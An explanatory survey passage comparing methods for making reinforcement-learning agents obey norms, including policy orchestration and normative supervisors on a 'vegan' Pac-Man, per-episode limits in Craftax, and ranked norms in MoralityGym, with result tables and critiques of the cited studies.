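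Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred human demonstrations, but for simplicity they had a program play the 100 games. They trained it with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten and had it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error.

The table shows the rewards the method learned from these games and from games played without the norm. The learned rewards are rescaled so that their absolute values add up to the same total as those of the game's own rewards.

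| Event | Game's reward | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from vegan play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 | +3 |
| Finishing the maze | +500 | +122 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +249 | −930 |
| Being caught | −500 | −837 | −225 |

The method correctly turned the bonus for eating a ghost into the largest penalty. The researchers made this much easier by describing each step with only these four events. If the players had been avoiding something else, such as frightening the ghosts, the method could not have represented it.

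### Switching between two policies

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a program that learns which of several options works best in each situation. The only feature of the situation that it observes is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each move, it receives

λ (r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R)

Here r_C is the reward learned from vegan play, r_R is the game's reward, and V_C and V_R are the values of the next state under the constraint policy and the game policy. The designer sets λ between 0 (only the game counts) and 1 (only the learned reward counts).

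Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, but almost none when it was above 0.22. The delivery robot's behavior changed just as suddenly when the penalty for crossing the garden passed 4. Using only the table's immediate rewards for eating a ghost, the gain and the penalty balance when λ is 200/(200 + 930), or about 0.18, which is roughly in line with the observed threshold.

At moderate settings above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use the game policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then switch back. This is sensible because Pac-Man can't break the norm when no ghost is scared.

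One weakness is that V_C and V_R are each calculated as if a single policy will make all the later moves. Ordinary Q-learning had the same flaw in the trolley problem with the guard. Here the game policy may take the agent on a detour to a power pellet so that it can eat ghosts, which the constraint policy will then prevent.

It is also unclear how much the orchestrator adds in this game. The constraint policy alone averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, so switching policies could add only about 100 points. Noothigattu and colleagues expect the orchestrator to help more when the demonstrators avoid wrongdoing but play badly, or when parts of a task are too dangerous or expensive to demonstrate. They also considered training one policy on the sum of the two rewards, but preferred switching because an observer can see which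 policy is in control.

They leave open how to handle demonstrators who follow different versions of a norm. Fitting one reward to all the demonstrators' games would settle the disagreement without anyone choosing a voting rule. Pooling people's comparisons does the same.

### Supervisors and penalties in the same game

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tests two of the methods from the previous section on vegan Pac-Man: the normative supervisor, which blocks forbidden moves during play, and norm-guided learning, which penalises them during training. The norm is explicit but indirect. Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

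The paper uses two mazes. The small one is a 5-by-3 grid with 11 dots, one power pellet and one ghost that moves at random. The larger one has two ghosts, and the agent there calculates its Q estimates from a few features instead of storing one for every state. Each agent played 1,000 test games. The table also includes results for the two policies in the orchestration study and for an answer-set filter, an alternative to the supervisor.

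| Method | Maze | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | Small | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor | Small | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided learning | Small | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | Small | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| No norm | Larger | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Supervisor | Larger | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Norm-guided learning | Larger | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
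| Both | Larger | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |
| Game policy | Orchestration study | | 1,676 | |
| Constraint policy | Orchestration study | | 1,269 | 0.03 |
| Orchestrator, λ above 0.22 | Orchestration study | | | Almost none |
| Answer-set filter | Pac-Man variants | | "Comparable" | |

Scores are comparable only within the same maze. The larger maze and the one in the orchestration study both have two ghosts, but their agents differed and were trained for different amounts of time. Noothigattu and colleagues report no win rates and show the orchestrator's own results only in a graph.

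On the small grid, the supervisor prevented every violation, but the agent's average score fell by 417 points. About 170 of those points were lost ghost bonuses, and most of the rest came from losing more games. The agent had learned its policy in a game where it could eat the ghost, and the supervisor stopped it only at the last moment, which probably left it in places where a player that avoids eating ghosts would not have gone.

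By contrast, the agent trained with norm-guided learning played well but still ate a ghost about once every seven games. Adding the supervisor, which permits a violation only when no move complies, almost eliminated these violations, so nearly all of them were avoidable. The theorem behind norm-guided learning guarantees compliance only for an agent that has found the optimal policy, which this agent evidently had not done after 9,000 training games on a tiny grid.

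In the larger maze, the two methods did about equally well. The paper calls norm-guided learning more effective, but the difference of 34 ghosts eaten against 43 in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance. With both methods combined, the agent ate 21, clearly fewer than with the supervisor alone. Compliance lowered the score almost entirely through lost bonuses. The norm-guided agent scored 318 points less than the agent with no norm and ate 1.6 fewer ghosts per game, which at 200 points each explains the whole difference.

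Ranking compliance strictly above score failed completely in this maze. Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the norm, just as the delivery robot never left the depot.

The answer-set filter, by Hatschka and colleagues, also blocks forbidden moves, but it represents norms as "weak constraints", each with a level and a weight. A solver minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. A norm on a higher level therefore outranks any number of norms below it, while three norms on the same level can together balance a fourth if each has a third of its weight. The supervisor's simple count of broken norms can't represent either relationship. Hatschka and colleagues describe their filter's performance on Pac-Man as comparable with earlier work and its results as ethically preferable.

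### Changing the norm

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, criticise orchestration because it gives no justification for the agent's choices and because a designer who builds norms into training has to retrain the agent whenever the norms change. They tried their supervisor, which needs no retraining, with several sets of rules, including a "vegetarian" one that lets Pac-Man eat only one of the two ghosts.

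*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* contains a direct test of this difference. In the larger maze, it adds a permission to eat the blue ghost while keeping the ban on the orange one:

| Method | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.831 | 0 |
| Norm-guided learning, original features | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Norm-guided learning, separate features for each colour | 0.813 | 0.020 |

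With the supervisor, Pac-Man used the new permission and obeyed the remaining ban. The norm-guided agent kept avoiding both ghosts, because one of its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. It could not learn to treat the two ghosts differently until it had a separate feature for each.

The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose the residents decide it may cross gardens with paved paths. A robot whose features don't distinguish paving from grass can't learn the new norm, however clearly the residents vote for it. A supervisor also needs to know which gardens are paved, but the designer would discover that need while writing the rule.

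### Whether the orchestrated agent is moral at all

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a philosophical objection to policy orchestration. Metanormative theory studies the general structure of standards such as morality and self-interest. Their argument has four steps:

1. To call behaviour moral is to say that it is good, right or justified by a moral standard.
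2. In reinforcement learning, a reward function and the aim of maximising it supply a standard. The game's score, for example, supplies a standard of self-interest for Pac-Man.
3. Morality and self-interest can conflict, so morality needs a reward function of its own.
4. The reward learned from vegan play mixes the two, because it includes points for dots and for winning as well as a penalty for eating ghosts.

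They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the orchestrated agent's behaviour moral or immoral.

The description of the reward is correct, although Knoks and Slavkovik misprint the learned reward for winning as ten times its real value, which makes the mixture of norm and points look more even than it is. Because of this mixture, setting λ to 1 doesn't produce a purely moral agent, since the constraint policy still collects dots. A designer also can't transfer the learned norm to another game without first separating it from the points, and the demonstrations alone don't show which parts of the players' behaviour were moral and which were just good play.

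That conclusion is too strong. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their agents by counting the ghosts eaten, separately from the score. If eating ghosts is wrong, that count is a moral standard for judging the agent's behaviour, whatever reward produced it. The objection shows only that the standard must come from something other than the learned reward.

A separate moral reward isn't enough either, as another example from Knoks and Slavkovik shows. In "Cake or Death", a thought experiment by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Its best policy is to ask a companion which is ethical and do what the companion says. Knoks and Slavkovik credit this design for having a distinct ethical reward, although they find the moral theory behind it very odd. Their test therefore checks whether a moral standard exists, not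 whether it is a good one. Norm-guided learning also passes because it keeps compliance separate from the score, but whether its Pac-Man is moral still depends on whether a blue ghost really counts as a person.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer more recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each moral value its own reward and ranks the values in a fixed order, but they object that the right order varies with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise may matter more than a smaller benefit to someone's welfare. The same objection applies to ordered restraining bolts, which also use one ranking of norms for all situations. Knoks and Slavkovik don't claim that their criterion alone should decide between methods.

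### Violations in the worst episodes

A count of ghosts per game is an average, and averages can hide a few terrible games. Singh and colleagues studied this problem in Craftax, where an agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive. They wrote three norms, each meant to forbid something that earns points:

- No Killing: don't kill harmless creatures such as cows. The agent can grow food instead.
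- Sustainability: don't harvest more than 8 units of wood in an episode.
- Proportional Force: don't kill a hostile creature that is more than 5 squares away.

The study compared four training methods. The first subtracts a fixed penalty of 10 for each violation, and in some versions also ends the episode after one or several violations. The second, a weight sweep, tries five weights on violations. The third, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty to meet a limit on average violations. The fourth applies a limit to each episode, using the smooth switch described earlier. Including extra control runs, the study trained 183 agents for a billion steps each.

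As in the garden example, a designer can score the average results or score each episode separately. If u is a formula that scores return R and violations V together, and E is the average over episodes, the two targets are:

- u(E[R], E[V]) for average results.
- E[u(R, V)] for separate episodes.

They differ when u isn't a simple weighted sum. Suppose u counts the return only if an episode has at most one violation, and also subtracts 1 for each violation. Two agents both earn 34 in every episode and commit ten violations in ten episodes:

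| Violations | Score, averaging first | Score, episode by episode |
|---|---|---|
| One in every episode | 33 | 33 |
| Ten in one episode, none in the other nine | 33 | 29.6 |

Averaging across episodes first treats the agents as equal. The per-episode criterion penalises the second agent because its nine clean episodes can't make up for the bad one. Singh and colleagues argue that this criterion is right for ethical harm, since treating one creature well does nothing for another that the agent has already killed. They recommend averaging for something like power consumption.

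The four methods had indistinguishable average results. Without a norm, the agent earned 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Every method reduced violations almost to zero, but doing so lowered the score by about 5 or 6 points.

They then compared three agents with similar returns on No Killing, over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Method | Average return | Violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one violation |
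|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Weight sweep | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The comparison with the Lagrangian is the fairest, and it shows a small but consistent advantage for the per-episode objective. The result for the weight sweep is less convincing. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favours the weight-sweep agent because its return was higher, but agents in this game earn more by killing more, and this agent committed violations nearly twice as often as the other two. A different weight, with a return of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes. If the returns were equal, the gap would probably be smaller than the one in the table.

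The gap was wider on Sustainability, where the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode objective and 3.73 for the Lagrangian. But one training run on Sustainability collapsed, and the agents used little of their allowance. Even the agent with no norm almost never broke Proportional Force, so it was not a useful test.

The per-episode agent in the table was allowed one killing per episode and used that allowance in about half of its episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%). A stricter version that allowed none almost never killed, but the ordinary penalty also reduced killings to about 1% of episodes, with a slightly higher return. The choice of criterion therefore matters most when the designer tolerates some violations but not many in the same episode.

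The study also comes close to comparing a learned norm with a written one. Singh and colleagues trained some agents on their written formula and others on a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons between episodes. These comparisons came from a rule the researchers wrote, not from human judgements. On No Killing, the two versions performed about equally well. On Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation, and the model wrongly scored three violations above one. Human judgements could leave the same gap, because people who have only seen a robot cross one garden give the model no evidence about a robot that crosses five.

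Singh and colleagues did not test a shield. In principle, a shield could enforce the Sustainability norm exactly by counting the wood and blocking the ninth harvest, but the experiment doesn't show how this would affect the agent's return.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small problems based on the trolley dilemma. An agent has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals and robots, and it can pull levers or push bystanders. The designers rank the norms for each problem and combine the agent's compliance with them into a score from 0 to 1. They weight the score so that a small improvement on a higher-ranked norm counts for more than perfect compliance with all the lower-ranked ones.

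In one problem, doing nothing kills five people, pulling a lever kills three, and pushing somebody onto the track kills only that person. With two norms, the paper's example gives the higher one a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The scores are then:

| Action | Deaths | "Don't harm anyone personally" first | "Minimise deaths" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
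| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The result depends almost entirely on the ranking, which someone has to choose. In the third column, saving two lives by pulling the lever adds only 0.002 to the score.

Rosen and colleagues compare five agents. One acts at random, one uses PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with only the task reward, and one uses PPO with a penalty for violations. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO), try to keep the average cost of violations below a limit. The main results include all five agents and cover 14 combinations of problem and ranking.

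PPO with a penalty scored highest in all 14, with scores between 0.79 and 1.00. CPO usually came second. PPO-Lagrangian scored lower than the random agent in 13 of the 14, and PPO without a penalty did so in 12. A random agent can score well when the top norm forbids pushing people, because it can satisfy the norm by wandering while the trolley kills five people. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent reaches its goal.

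The Lagrangian method's failure here is surprising, since it performed well in Craftax. The reason may be the choice of limit or the way MoralityGym combines norms with very unequal weights into a single cost. Neither the Lagrangian method nor a penalty is reliably better, and a well-chosen penalty can beat a formal constraint. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often fail when norms have an order of priority. They wrote the rankings themselves, and none of the five agents had a shield.

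### What a designer gets from each method

The table compares the methods on five practical points. The figures come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Violations | Task score | Source of the norm | Explanation available | To change the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy orchestration | Almost no ghosts above the λ threshold | At most 1,370 without eating ghosts | Games played by a program | Which policy is in control | Collect new demonstrations and retrain |
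| Normative supervisor | 0 to 0.043 ghosts per game | Very low on the small grid, good in the larger maze | Researchers' rules | The norm that ruled out a move, and a record of violations | Edit the rules |
| Norm-guided learning | 0.034 to 0.142 ghosts per game | Good in both mazes | Researchers' rules | The norms behind each penalty in training | Edit the rules, retrain and perhaps add features |
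| Supervisor and norm-guided learning | 0.001 to 0.021 ghosts per game | Good in both mazes | Researchers' rules | As for the supervisor | Edit the rules, and retrain for good play |
| Answer-set filter | "Ethically preferable" | "Comparable" | Researchers' rules, with levels and weights | The constraints that a move would break | Edit the constraints |
| Per-episode objective | Over the limit in 0.4% of No Killing episodes | 34.2, against 37.1 with no norm | Researchers' formula | The limit and the running count | Retrain |
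| PPO with a penalty | Compliance scores of 0.79 to 1.00 | Not part of the compliance score | Researchers' ranking | The norms broken at each step | Retrain |

The researchers are the only people listed in the column on the source of the norm. Residents' votes could replace the researchers' choices in every row, not only in a supervisor's rules, but each method would require different questions. Residents would have to say how many violations they would tolerate in one episode for the per-episode objective, and rank the norms for MoralityGym.

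If the residents can state their norm and expect to revise it, the Pac-Man results favour using both a supervisor and penalties during training. The supervisor can enforce a new rule at once, and retraining can then restore the quality of the robot's deliveries. If the residents can recognise a bad crossing but can't say what makes it bad, a supervisor has no rule to enforce, so the designer has to rely on a learned norm. There is much less evidence for that case, because programs supplied all the demonstrations and comparisons in these experiments.
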